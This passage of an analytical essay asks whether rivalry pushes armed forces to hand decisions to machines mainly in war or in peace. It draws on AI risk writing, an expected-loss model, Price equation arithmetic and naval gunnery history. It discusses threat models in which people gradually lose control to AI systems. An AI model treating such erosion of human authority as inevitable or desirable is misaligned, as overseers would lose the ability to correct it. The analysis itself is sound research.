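# Do militaries hand decisions to machines mainly in wartime? Slow change in peace and fast adaptation in war

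## The claim that rivalry forces militaries to delegate, and why timing matters

Delegation means giving a machine a task or decision that a person used to handle. Armed forces have done this for more than a century. Mechanical computers calculated where to point naval guns, radar-directed guns later tracked aircraft automatically, and missiles now steer themselves to targets a pilot has chosen. By 2015, at least 30 countries had defences for bases and vehicles that could fire on incoming attacks by themselves under human supervision, because such attacks arrive too fast for people to respond manually. Many AI risk researchers think rivalry between states leaves every armed force little choice but to delegate more, even if its commanders would rather not.

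If rivalry does force militaries to delegate, much still depends on when the pressure acts. Steady pressure would show up in budgets, rules and training, and governments would have to resist it every year. If it acted mainly in war, there would be long periods with little pressure, then a few months in which people handed over many decisions with hardly any time to check what they were delegating.

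### The argument from speed

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gave an early statement of the argument. Sensors deliver more information than a headquarters staff can read, so commanders adopt AI systems to sort it faster. The fighting then speeds up and leaves people less time to judge well, which gives commanders a reason to adopt more AI. Eventually nobody can follow the battle unaided, and commanders hand the decisions to AI systems. This can happen even if no one wants it. Leaders might put the risk of losing control of a superhuman weapon system at 10 per cent and still accept it, if they thought that refusing meant a 99 per cent chance of losing a war.

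Later versions of the argument have the same structure. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes people losing authority through small, sensible-looking decisions that each save time or money, until human approval amounts to clicking "accept" over and over. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) extends the claim to whole states, arguing that countries that rely on people for defence may fall behind those willing to give AI systems more power. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) makes the strongest claim, that military leaders "will inevitably conclude" that faster and possibly cheaper systems should replace human operators, and that a decision not to adopt them may look irresponsible. It adds that each state might do best to insist that its adversaries keep people in charge.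 "Inevitably" is too strong, because the argument rests on incentives alone and the paper gives no example of an armed force that decided to replace its operators for these reasons and did so.

The military version of the argument rests on the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a standard model of combat in which the side that completes the cycle faster gains the advantage. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) argues that direct human control inside the cycle loses the speed that made the machine attractive, and proposes that people set the mission instead of controlling each action. *The Singularity Warfare* (2025) cites a 2016 Chinese defence ministry statement that predicted the tempo of combat would rise to a "singularity". It also quotes the analyst Paul Scharre, who thinks that if AI-driven swarms proved successful, other militaries might have to adopt them too in order to survive.

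Scharre's "if" matters. Swarms have to prove successful somewhere before the others must follow.

### The premise about steady punishment

Hendrycks and his co-authors make the same argument about companies, where the pressure is easy to see. A clothing maker with hand looms loses sales to the mills every week and can see the loss in its accounts. An army that keeps a person in each decision loses nothing until it faces an opponent that delegated more and gained by it, and many armies go decades without fighting anyone of comparable strength. Applying the argument to armies therefore assumes that competition steadily harms slow adopters. People who make the argument rarely state this assumption, and it may be false.

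Wars are common. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites a count of 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most in a series that starts in 1946. But an army suffers no losses in a war it isn't fighting. It can only learn from watching that war, and it may not do so.

In the 10-and-99 example, the 99 per cent is the chance of losing *given that a war comes*, so the choice depends on how likely war is. Let *q* be the chance of war over the period that leaders care about. Suppose that delegating brings the 10 per cent risk of losing control whether or not war comes. Suppose also, generously to delegation, that a force that delegates never loses a war. If leaders count both disasters as equally bad, the expected loss is 0.99*q* from refusing and 0.10 from delegating, so delegation is better only when *q* exceeds about 10 per cent.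 A government that puts the chance of a major war at 2 per cent should therefore refuse, while one already at war (*q* = 1) should delegate. If leaders count loss of control as five times as bad as defeat, the threshold rises to about 50 per cent. If they count it as ten times as bad, even a certain war does not justify delegating.

The result changes if the machine is dangerous only in combat, because *q* then multiplies both sides and cancels. But a force in that position can keep the machine in storage until fighting starts, as long as it can deploy it quickly enough.

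Proponents of the argument can reply with the story that the 2023 overview uses to illustrate automated warfare. In the story, tension is rising but nobody is fighting. Officers fear a surprise attack that would arrive before they could respond, so they reluctantly automate retaliation, one link of the command chain after another, and a false alarm then starts the war. All the delegation happens in peacetime, driven by fear rather than defeat. Delegation pressure is therefore best defined as the military cost that a force *expects or suffers* if it does not delegate. A force can expect that cost many years before suffering it.

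A military's expectations about war constrain it less than defeat does, because they can be wrong for a long time without anyone finding out. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) warns that states may bring AI into decisions about war because of perceived threats, which the sellers of the tools may have exaggerated, and because of a race that may be more rhetoric than fact. Such pressure could still lead a military to adopt AI, but it would have little to do with what happens to slow adopters in battle.

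Two of the real cases in the 2023 overview did not depend on a war. An AI system beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5-0 in simulated dogfights in 2020, and a 2014 leak showed that the US National Security Agency was developing a program to block cyberattacks automatically. The two cases of weapons in use both come from fighting: a drone that probably attacked retreating forces in Libya in March 2020 with no operator overseeing it, and an Israeli drone swarm in May 2021. Four examples prove very little, but they suggest that the development and deployment of these systems may follow different timetables.

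### How armed forces change

Rivalry can change armed forces in two ways. One is learning, in which a surviving organisation changes in response to evidence about what works, as when an army reforms after a defeat. The other is selection by elimination, in which a population changes because members with some trait are destroyed, or lose their standing, more often than others. If victors disband slow adopters more often than fast ones, the remaining armies will on average be quicker to adopt, even if none of them learned anything.

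Hendrycks and his co-authors base their argument on natural selection. They cite the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for it (individuals differ, they pass on their characteristics, and the variants multiply at different rates) and argue that AI systems meet them. It is doubtful that armies do, since states seldom disappear.

The other distinction is between innovation, a major peacetime change in how a force fights, and adaptation, a change in weapons, tactics or organisation made during a war in response to combat. The tank, which *Superintelligence Strategy* uses to show that a pioneer can fall behind, went through both. Britain put the first tanks into battle in the middle of the First World War, which was adaptation. Germany built its armoured divisions in the 1930s, which was innovation. The Allies had fallen behind, but they did not suffer for it until they were at war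 in 1940.

### What there is to delegate

"Handing decisions to machines" covers a range of tasks, and the pressure need not be equal on all of them.

| Task | What the machine does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating | Works out where to aim | Find, follow and choose the target, and fire |
| Tracking | Follows a target as it moves | Choose the target and fire |
| Nominating targets | Proposes or ranks things to attack | Accept or reject each proposal |
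| Choosing a target | Settles which object to attack | Authorise the shot, or stop it |
| Firing | Releases the weapon without further approval | Set the area, time and rules beforehand |

The order is only approximate, since a land mine fires without calculating or tracking anything. Handing a machine a task low on the ladder can also leave a person with little to decide in a task that is formally still theirs. Software that proposes or ranks targets but leaves the formal decision to a person is a decision-support system. How much that person decides depends on human review, meaning the time they have, the information in front of them, and their power to refuse. Much of the dispute about AI targeting in Gaza and Iran is about how much the people reviewing targets really decide.

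Officials and campaigners usually describe the human role with a different set of terms. With a human *in* the loop, a person selects the target or approves each attack. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes common definitions of "on" and "out of" the loop. A weapon with a human *on* the loop can select and attack targets while an operator supervises and can override it. A weapon with a human *out* of the loop selects and attacks targets with no human input. A ship's defensive gun in automatic mode, with an officer ready to switch it off, has a human on the loop. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which governs autonomy in US weapons, draws similar distinctions. The directive's categories depend mainly on what the operator does and much less on how sophisticated the technology is, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

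The terms are ambiguous even for ordinary equipment. *Principles into Practice* uses the example of the AMRAAM, a radar-guided missile carried by fighter aircraft. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, judges it hostile and fires. The missile flies to a set volume of space, turns on its own radar, picks up the aircraft and works out the interception. The human is in the loop if the loop is the decision to launch, but out of it if the loop is the last part of the flight. The case is less puzzling on the ladder, because the pilot chose the target and fired, and the machine took over tracking and terminal guidance, the automatic steering of a weapon to a target already chosen.

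A military can delegate a good deal to machines without breaking a rule, so what it does is better evidence of delegation than its policy is. US policy does not require a human in the loop, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, although a Defense Department official told reporters for NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The wording is also subject to change. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes, a review every year after that. A House committee concerned about AI-generated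 target lists wanted to extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

### Three possible answers

The pressure to delegate may act mainly in war. Kempkey and her co-authors suggest that time pressure and scarcity favour hasty deployment, and that a long war that wears down staffs gives militaries a reason to replace them with AI. They consider both effects plausible but conditional. Evidence for this view would include machines that sat unused for years and then entered service within months of the first heavy losses, human review that shrank as the number of targets grew, and forces at peace that could have bought the same equipment but didn't.

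Another possibility is that rivalry also pushes militaries to delegate in peacetime, as they prepare for war and watch others fight. Kempkey and colleagues think it likely that smaller wars speed up military AI competition, because they demonstrate new capabilities and spread them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating nuclear launch decisions, and suggests that such automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. The superpowers never fought each other, so fear of war was enough in the Soviet case. Evidence for this answer would be militaries that delegate before they fight, or that change their equipment and rules after watching others fight.

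One recent document fits both answers. The Pentagon's AI strategy (Department of War, 2026), issued in January 2026 when the United States was in no major war, told officials that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". It asked for the newest commercial models to be in service within 30 days of public release, set up a monthly board to waive non-statutory requirements, and instructed staff to weigh risks "as if we were at war". Rivalry was therefore putting pressure on the department in something close to peacetime. But a secretary who has to order a department to behave as though it were at war presumably thinks it would not otherwise do so.

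The remaining possibility is that the pressure to delegate is weak or reversible, even in war. Armed forces like equipment that behaves predictably, and Kempkey and her co-authors think this preference could outweigh the gain in speed. Armed forces also have reasons to want a person who can refuse. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a computer warning of five American missiles to be false, and it later emerged that the satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. Evidence for this possibility would include forces that kept people involved in decisions during hard wars and did not suffer for it, or forces that took back control after a machine failed.

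A weapon that first appears in a war may be the product of a decision made ten years earlier, so the test has to separate the dates of design, permission and use. Technology also improves whether or not anyone is fighting. The war in Ukraine has coincided with very fast progress in AI, and its armies might have delegated some of the same decisions anyway because the machines had become good and cheap. The most useful comparisons are between forces at war and forces at peace that could get the same machines in the same years.

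## How much the destruction of losers can explain

An army can copy a rival within months, but selection by elimination happens only when a state loses badly enough to disappear. How well the analogy with natural selection fits armies therefore depends on how often and when states are eliminated.

### From firms to states

The elimination argument came to the study of world politics from economics. Standard theory assumed that firms maximise their profits, but by the 1940s there was a good deal of evidence that managers could not make the necessary calculations. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, replied that they don't need to, because firms that make losses disappear and leave the profitable ones, whatever their managers were thinking. He imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago by roads they pick at random, when only one road has petrol stations.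 After a while, the only travellers still moving are those who happened to pick that road, though an observer might credit them with foresight.

The same reasoning allows predictions that ignore what people intend. Suppose wages rise, and every employer tells a survey that he has not changed his workforce. Firms that happened to use less labour now have lower costs, so more of them survive, and the average firm ends up using less labour. In the same way, every general could sincerely refuse to let a machine choose a target, and machines might still end up choosing most targets, provided that the armies that refused kept losing and disappearing. This is the strongest form of the claim that rivalry forces delegation, because reluctance makes no difference to the outcome.

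*One analogy can hide another* (2009), a study of Alchian's early career, traces his interest in uncertainty to his work on military systems analysis at the RAND Corporation.

Kenneth Waltz applied the argument to states in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the founding text of neorealism, which explains what states do by the pressures of a system with no government above them. *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection* (Rendall, 2022) traces how Waltz drew on Alchian. Waltz does not cite Alchian in the book, but he compares states to firms in a market and describes the same two mechanisms: competition, which weeds out states with imprudent policies, and socialisation, his word for states imitating the successful. Alchian had also given imitation a large role and thought that uncertainty encouraged it, because a manager who can't work out the best policy can copy whoever is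 doing well, and has an excuse if it fails.

### How often states die

Jason Sharman objects in *War, Selection, and Micro-States* (2015) that states hardly ever die. More than one in ten firms in the United States goes out of business each year, while the yearly death rate for states has been under one in a thousand since 1815. He also found no link between military weakness and state death.

The lack of a link between weakness and elimination damages the elimination argument more than the low rate of elimination does. Even slow elimination eventually changes a population if it mostly removes the weak, but if it removes weak and strong alike, it won't favour any military practice however long it continues.

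Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, reached a similar view from a statistical study of state death, calling the relationship between power and survival "tenuous". Location mattered more. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die, because each rival feared the other would take the territory first. The legal scholar John Setear, whom Rendall quotes, makes the same point about the Second World War. Germany overran Belgium and Norway but left Switzerland and Sweden alone, and it is hard to believe that Swiss and Swedish foreign policy had been so much better.

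The exact rate depends on which states one counts. Fazal's later book, *State Death*, starts from the fact that nearly half the states on the map in 1816 no longer exist. That is roughly a third of one per cent a year, several times Sharman's figure. Most of the gap probably comes from the many states founded since 1816, a large share of which have existed mainly in the period after 1945, when violent state death almost stopped. Even the higher rate is tiny compared with the rate at which businesses fail. It is close to an estimate cited in *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* for clans of New Guinea horticulturalists, about 10 per cent of which died out every 25 years.

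Fazal credits the low rate of violent state death to a norm against conquest that the United States has upheld, and warns that such deaths could become common again if American power or preferences shifted.

Rendall accepts that even states as different as Norway, Niger and North Korea survive easily, but argues that selection affects which states become and remain great powers. Sweden stopped competing for that status after the 17th century and had three fairly tranquil centuries. Prussia kept competing, rose to the top, and ended up as a partitioned Germany. It was less secure than Sweden but did far more to shape world politics. Rendall therefore defines a state's fitness as its expected influence over international relations.

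With this reply, part of the argument holds. The habits of a state that is slow to delegate count for less once it stops being a great power, even if it survives, and the AI risk argument is mostly about great powers. But there are few great powers at any time, and they rise and fall for many reasons. Rendall himself lists coal and steel, institutions and ideology. Nobody could therefore say with much confidence that a great power fell because it kept people involved in decisions to fire weapons.

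A practice can also spread while its pioneer falls, because others copy it. Rendall's example is modern nationalism, which let Napoleonic France conquer half of Europe. Germany copied it, unified, and then eclipsed France. Similarly, Germany showed in 1940 what armoured divisions could do. It then lost the war and its army, but the practice survived because the victors had by then formed armoured divisions of their own.

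Rendall also points out, drawing on Setear, that state deaths come in waves. Clusters around the Franco-Prussian War and the world wars interrupt long periods with few deaths. Any effect of elimination on armed forces is therefore concentrated in large wars and their aftermath. A government in a quiet decade faces almost none of it, although it may fear the next wave.

### Copying and elimination in numbers

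The Price equation, which the geneticist George Price published in 1970, can be used to compare copying with elimination. Price wrote it for biology, but it relies on very few biological assumptions. *Chemical Heredity as Group Selection at the Molecular Level* (2018) notes that Price thought selection could apply to collections of inanimate objects, which neither reproduce nor inherit anything, so the equation can reasonably be applied to states.

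In words, the average level of a trait in a population changes for two reasons. Members with the trait may survive more often than members without it, and the survivors may themselves change. In symbols, in the form that *The Price equation program* (2018) gives:

Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)

Here *z* is 1 for a state that has the trait and 0 for one that doesn't, so the average z̄ is the share of states that have it, and Δz̄ is the change in that share. A state's fitness, *w*, is its chance of surviving the period divided by the average chance. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is positive when states with the trait survive more often than the rest. Δ*z* is the change within a single state, which is 1 if it adopts the trait. E means the average over all states. The equation multiplies Δ*z* by *w*, so a state that dies adds nothing to this average, even if it adopted the trait in its last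 months.

In a hypothetical case, half of all states have a trait, such as automatic tracking of aircraft, that cuts a state's yearly risk of elimination from 0.0015 to 0.0005. The average risk is then one in a thousand, slightly above Sharman's figure. These assumptions favor the explanation by elimination, because they make states without the trait three times as likely to be eliminated, whereas Sharman found no military advantage in survival.

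In the first year nobody copies, so E(*w*Δ*z*) is zero and the covariance accounts for all of the change. States with the trait have a fitness of 0.9995 ÷ 0.9990, or about 1.0005. The covariance is the average of *w* times *z* minus the product of their averages, which is 0.5 × 1.0005 − 0.5, or about 0.00025. The share of states with the trait therefore rises by about 0.025 percentage points. After 50 years it is about 51 per cent. In a world of 200 states, split evenly at the start, about seven of the hundred without the trait would have been eliminated by then, and two or three of the hundred with it.

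The same threefold advantage has very different effects at other rates of elimination:

| Population | Average eliminated per year | Share with the trait after 50 years, starting from half |
|---|---|---|
| States since 1815 | 0.1% | 51% |
| States on the map in 1816 | 0.35% | 54% |
| New Guinea clans | 0.42% | 55% |
| US firms | 10% | over 99% |

An economist can therefore rely on elimination to change an industry within a generation, but someone who makes the same argument about armies cannot.

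Now suppose that a war begins, no state dies, and each month 5 per cent of the states without the trait copy it. The covariance is zero, so all the change comes from E(*w*Δ*z*). In the first month that is 0.5 × 0.05, or 2.5 percentage points, about as much as elimination achieves in a century. After two years, 0.95²⁴, or 29 per cent, of the original non-adopters still lack the trait, and the share of states with it is about 85 per cent. Elimination alone would take more than 1,700 years to reach that share.

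Even very rare copying has as much effect as elimination. At the start of the example, the two have equal effects if one non-adopter in 2,000 copies the trait each year. With a hundred non-adopters, that is one state copying it every 20 years.

Waves of state death do not change this much. If a great war multiplies both risks by twenty for six years, it destroys about a sixth of the states without the trait, but the share with the trait rises only from 50 to 53 per cent. Rendall's version of selection produces a larger change. If states with the trait gained influence 1 per cent a year faster than the others, their share of all influence would rise from 50 to 62 per cent in 50 years, even if no state died. This is still far slower than copying in the example.

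These risks and copying rates are illustrative. The example leaves out the founding of new states, which has far outpaced the destruction of old ones. It also leaves out states that abandon the trait or copy it badly, and the possibility that the trait helps only while few others have it. It gives Niger and Russia equal weight, except in the calculation about influence. It also puts every non-adopter under the same wartime pressure, although most states take no part in most wars.

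More importantly, the example assumes that states copy quickly in war. If 5 per cent of non-adopters copied the trait each year in peacetime, the share would still reach 85 per cent, but in 24 years instead of 24 months. The arithmetic therefore gives good reason to think that copying matters much more than the destruction of losers, but not that copying happens mainly in wartime. Whether it does depends on when armed forces are able to learn.

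*The Price equation program* shows how to divide the change in a trait into selection between groups and selection within them. Elimination is much faster inside an army than between states, since a long war can destroy battalions in weeks and end commanders' careers. But the army usually rebuilds a destroyed battalion. Headquarters decides whether the new one gets the old equipment and methods, and may well keep them even if they led to the loss. The loss then improves the army only through learning, if someone draws the right conclusion from it.

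### When an army can learn

Sharman gives five conditions for learning: frequent feedback, a slowly changing environment, simple causation, an incentive to learn, and the ability to put the lesson into practice. War makes some of these conditions easier to meet and others harder.

Armies get little feedback in peacetime on how well their methods work. They have exercises, simulations and reports of wars fought by others, but an officer can spend a whole career teaching a doctrine (the official account of how the force should fight) without seeing it tested against an enemy. In a long war, soldiers see their methods tested daily, as when a gun crew sees whether the aircraft it fired at came down.

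Conditions are usually more stable in peace. Technology still changes, but no enemy is studying last week's attack in order to defeat the next one. In war, an enemy changes its methods because the other side has found something that works. Alchian explains why this is a serious problem for anyone learning by trial and error. The method works only if each trial can be recognised as a success or a failure, and if small improvements lead all the way to the best position. He compares the learner to a short-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of its own rock but may have to go down again to reach the top of the mound. If conditions keep changing, the learner can't compare today's result with yesterday's, and trial and error "becomes survival or death".

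Alchian thought a market could still find successful methods under these conditions, because many firms try different things at once. An army may be able to do the same by letting its units experiment and copying the ones that succeed. That is an inference from economic theory, but the armies of the First World War did learn while their enemies were adapting to them, so learning is possible in a changing environment.

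The length of an army's adaptation cycle, the time from a problem appearing at the front to a working answer in general use, then becomes critical. If the enemy defeats an answer six months after the problem appears, an army with a two-month cycle gets four months of use from it, while an army with an eight-month cycle issues equipment that is already obsolete. Fast learners gain an advantage in war, but slow learners can end up worse off than they would be facing a fixed problem.

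How easily an army can tell what caused a result depends more on the task than on whether there is a war. The outcome of a campaign has too many causes for anyone to isolate one, as the fates of Belgium and Switzerland suggest. It is much easier to test whether terminal guidance helps a drone hit its target after jamming cuts its radio link. A few dozen flights with the guidance and a few dozen without would provide much of the answer. It is harder to tell whether software picks better targets than an officer does, because it may take months to find out who was in a building that was hit, if anyone ever does. Armies at war should therefore learn faster about aiming, tracking and terminal guidance than about choosing targets.

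The incentive to learn is stronger in war. In peacetime a service can protect its favourite equipment and its share of the budget with little visible harm, but in war soldiers die as a result and the country may be defeated. Even so, the people in charge may not share their country's incentive. A commander who sees that a plan is failing may still find it safer for himself to continue. Rendall gives the example of the Athenian general Nicias, who kept his army in Sicily in the fifth century BC because he would rather die at the enemy's hands than face an unjust sentence at home.

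It is hard to say whether war makes armies better able to put lessons into practice. Governments at war spend more and can waive procurement rules. But factories are short of parts, experienced instructors are dead or at the front, and a brigade holding a trench can't spend six weeks on a training ground. A peacetime army has time and training grounds but often lacks money or permission.

On balance, a long war should help an army learn faster where feedback is quick and the causes of success and failure are clear, as long as the army can keep up with the enemy's changes. There is much less reason to expect this for tasks whose results nobody can measure.

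Forces also have to see a practice to copy it. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* gives the example of lobster crews, who can copy a radio antenna they see on a neighbour's boat but can't see a good bookkeeping system, so the system may spread only if the groups without one tend to fail. Engineers can likewise take apart a captured drone and find the guidance chip, but opponents can only guess how carefully an enemy officer checks a list of proposed targets. An army that guesses wrong may cut its own human review to match a rival that never cut its review at all. Elimination could correct that mistake only if armies that reviewed targets badly kept disappearing, which would take centuries at anything like the historical rate of state death.

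## Why armed services change slowly in peacetime

In peacetime, an armed service gets little feedback from combat, but every year it still has to decide what to buy, what to teach and whom to promote. It makes those decisions on other grounds, and the officers who benefit from them aren't necessarily the ones who would fight best.

### What a service rewards when nobody is fighting

Exercises are a poor substitute for combat, according to *Military Organizations, the Business of War, and what it means for Innovation*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes. Taking a full corps of two or three divisions into the field costs so much that armies almost never do it, and realistic training would kill people. An officer with a better method therefore can't prove in peacetime that it is better than the old one.

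Armed services also have a respectable reason to keep the old method. Battle is so confusing that soldiers rely on everyone following the same doctrine. A force about to fight may be better off with a poor doctrine that everyone has learned than with none, so even good evidence against the doctrine can arrive too late to be useful. Mistakes can also have enormous consequences. Churchill called Admiral Jellicoe, who commanded Britain's main fleet in the First World War, the only man who could lose the war in an afternoon.

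Armed services win their budgets by persuading ministers and legislators of what a future war would require, and nobody can check the forecast until the war comes. An air force that has spent decades asking for more piloted aircraft would damage its case by announcing that a machine could replace the pilots. The American budget process also favours existing programmes. Clare (2026) points out in *Delegate to Innovate* that when Congress can't agree on new spending, it passes a continuing resolution, which keeps the government funded but prevents new programmes from starting.

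Promotion has a similar effect. A doctor who falls out with one hospital can move to another, but a tank officer can't take his skills to a rival army, so he depends on the good opinion of superiors who usually made their careers in the established branches. The MIT notes suggest that loyalty to the horse, the tank or the piloted fighter helps keep officers motivated in peacetime. That loyalty also gives them a reason to resist any replacement.

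Procurement adds its own delay. Clare cites an official estimate that major American programmes take 12 years on average to deliver a working capability. The political appointees who oversee buying have typically stayed about 18 months, so a programme of that length spans the terms of eight of them, and hardly anyone who starts one is still there to take the credit or the blame. Clare thinks each official is being sensible rather than timid in protecting his own part of the programme from risk, but the resulting delays add up.

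Peace only partly explains why armed services change slowly. Clare's counterexamples include Hyman Rickover, who produced the first nuclear submarine within five years of the US Navy's decision to build a nuclear propulsion programme, and Bernard Schriever, who delivered intercontinental missiles in about the same time. Both had powers that the Pentagon normally divides among many offices, and both could point to an obvious Soviet threat. Clare also reports that the United States now takes roughly twice as long as China to field new equipment. Yet China has not fought a major war since 1979, while American forces spent two decades fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, so institutions must account for a good part of the American delay.

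### Gunfire at sea

The standard story of a military service resisting change is the US Navy's response, around 1900, to a better way of aiming guns. The historian Elting Morison told it in an essay later famous as "Gunfire at Sea". Morison (1950) chose a navy because it resembles a small society under laboratory conditions, where the effects of a new idea are easy to follow.

A ship's roll keeps swinging its guns off target. Before 1898, the gun pointer, the sailor who aimed and fired, estimated the range, raised the barrel to match, and waited for the roll to bring his sights onto the target. He fired slightly after deciding to, so he had to decide before the sights were on the target, and each pointer needed long practice to learn his own lag. Some guns had telescopes, but these recoiled with the barrel into the pointer's eye, so pointers rarely used them when firing.

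In 1898 Percy Scott, captain of the British warship HMS *Scylla*, watched his crews shoot badly in rough weather and noticed one gun pointer doing better than the rest. Without realising it, the man was turning the wheel that raised and lowered his gun to cancel part of the ship's roll. Scott changed the gearing so that every pointer could do this easily. He mounted the telescope on a sleeve, so that it stayed still while the barrel recoiled, and rigged a small moving target at the muzzle for daily practice. With this method, called continuous-aim firing, a pointer could keep his sights on the target throughout the roll and fire when he was ready. Within a year the *Scylla* was setting records. Scott had invented none of the main components, and even the telescopes had been on ships for at least eight years.

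William Sims, a junior American officer, met Scott on the China Station in 1900, copied his method on his own ship and got similar results. Over two years he sent Washington 13 reports that gave Scott's scores and his own and described what was wrong with American gears and sights. The Navy's bureaus filed the early reports without replying. Sims then made his language deliberately offensive and sent copies to other officers in the fleet, so that Washington had to answer.

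The chief of the Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the guns, replied that American equipment was generally as good as British equipment. He concluded that any fault must lie with the pointers, whose training was the job of the ships' officers. He also said that continuous-aim firing was impossible, because in the bureau's experiments five men working the elevating gear of a six-inch gun could not move it fast enough to compensate for a roll of five degrees in ten seconds.

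But the bureau had run the experiments on land at the Washington Navy Yard. At sea, a gun's inertia tends to hold it steady while the deck moves beneath it, which makes the pointer's work much easier. Crews on Scott's ships and some American ones were already doing what the bureau had found impossible. Officials then called Sims an egotist and accused him of falsifying evidence.

Sims ended the deadlock by writing directly to President Theodore Roosevelt. In 1902 Roosevelt brought him home and made him Inspector of Target Practice, a post he kept for the rest of Roosevelt's presidency.

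In 1899 five ships of the North Atlantic Squadron each fired for five minutes at an old lightship 1,600 yards away and hit its sails twice in total. Six years later, at the same range, one gunner hit a target of 75 by 25 feet 15 times in a minute, and half of those shots landed inside a 50-inch square. This comparison exaggerates the typical gain because it sets a whole squadron against one excellent gunner, but Morison puts the overall increase in accuracy at about 3,000 per cent.

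Lack of combat can't fully explain the resistance, because the Navy had just fought a war. American ships fired thousands of shots at the Spanish in 1898 and only a handful hit, according to Acquisition Talk's *The process of military innovation* (2021). But the Navy won, so nobody had to answer for the misses. The bureau was also judging equipment it was responsible for.

The Navy was also somewhat less resistant to change than this story suggests. In September 1900 it issued a general order on gunnery instruction, based on proposals from the captain of a training ship. *Gunnery and Turret Design* (U.S. Naval Institute, 1921) calls this the first real start on systematic gunnery training. Four years passed between Scott's discovery and Sims's appointment, a third of the time a major American programme now takes.

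### Civilians, senior officers and promotion

The Sims affair fits the best-known theory of why services change. In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), the political scientist Barry Posen argued that services, like other large organisations, want autonomy and predictability, and that innovation threatens both. They keep doing what they already do until a foreign threat frightens civilian leaders into intervening, usually with the help of "mavericks", officers with unconventional ideas who supply the expertise that politicians lack.

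Posen tested this on Britain, France and Germany between the world wars. In his account, British ministers pushed a reluctant Royal Air Force (RAF) towards fighter defence, and Hitler backed the officers who wanted fast armoured warfare. French politicians largely left their army alone, and it kept a slow, centrally controlled method of fighting that failed in 1940. If Posen is right, peacetime pressure to delegate should rise and fall with how threatened a government feels.

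Stephen Rosen disagreed, first in a 1988 article and then in a book, *Winning the Next War* (1991). In the book, he argued that civilians can speed up a change already under way but can rarely create one that lasts, because they don't control who will be running the service in 20 years. Mavericks often make matters worse. Billy Mitchell, the American airman who campaigned publicly for air power, drew attention to the issue but hardened his opponents' resistance.

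Rosen argues that lasting innovation starts with senior officers whom the service already respects. They notice a broad change in the conditions of war and develop a new theory of victory, an account of how the service will win the next war. They turn the theory into tasks that officers can practise, and create a promotion path for the young officers who practise them. The change is secure once those officers hold the senior commands, which takes about a generation.

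Rosen's best evidence against Posen is President Kennedy's attempt to make the US Army take up counterinsurgency, the fight against guerrillas. Kennedy could point to a threat and had a strong interest in the subject, but officers complied on paper while resisting the actual change. Advising a foreign army did little for an officer's career, so ambitious officers had good reason to avoid it.

Kennedy failed where Roosevelt had succeeded, probably in large part because he sought a bigger change. Rosen distinguishes innovation, which changes how a main branch fights or creates a new branch, from reform, which improves how a service performs a job it already accepts. Continuous-aim firing was a reform because it made naval guns more accurate while battleship officers still commanded battleships. Counterinsurgency would have changed the Army's purpose. The strategist Bernard Brodie, cited in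 the MIT notes, thought that militaries accept better weapons fairly readily but struggle with what the weapons imply for tactics and organisation. Friedman, Sapolsky and Green's *US Military Innovation Since the Cold War* finds the same pattern more recently, in services that acquired new technology but did not change their organisation or doctrine to match.

In peacetime, an armed service should therefore find it easier to accept a machine that helps a gun crew track aircraft than one that makes fighter pilots unnecessary, even if both are equally reliable.

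Competition between and within services complicates this. According to *Military Innovation Studies* (Griffin 2017), Adam Grissom sorted explanations of military innovation into four schools in a 2006 survey of the research. Posen's work is central to the school that focuses on relations between civilians and officers, and Rosen's to the one that focuses on competition between branches of the same service. The other two focus on competition between services and on military culture.

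Competition between services can speed up change, because a service that refuses a new job may lose the job and its funding to another. During the Cold War the US Navy had a strong reason to put nuclear missiles on submarines, since otherwise the Air Force would have had most of the nuclear mission. But the boundaries between services can also block change. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare notes, when General William DePuy was rewriting US Army doctrine in the 1970s, he left the deeper battlefield to the airmen because he thought reforming his own service would be difficult enough.

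Griffin complains that scholars in the four schools seldom test their explanations against each other and prefer to treat them as complementary. That makes it hard to say which mechanism matters most. Grissom criticized all four schools for looking mainly at change from the top down and missing what units in the field work out for themselves.

Such change can happen in peacetime too. In the early 1990s, National Guard fighter pilots worked with programmers at the Georgia Institute of Technology on FalconView, mapping software that let them plan F-16 missions on ordinary personal computers. It became popular because novices could use it quickly, and it brought its users into conflict with the military bureaucracy. The story comes from Jon Lindsay's *Information Technology and Military Power*, which Grossman and three other reviewers discuss in *Book Review*. The pilots needed neither a new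 theory of victory nor a minister, but they were not trying to replace anybody.

### Aircraft carriers and air defence

Two of the most important systems of the Second World War came largely out of peacetime work, so services can make big changes without a war.

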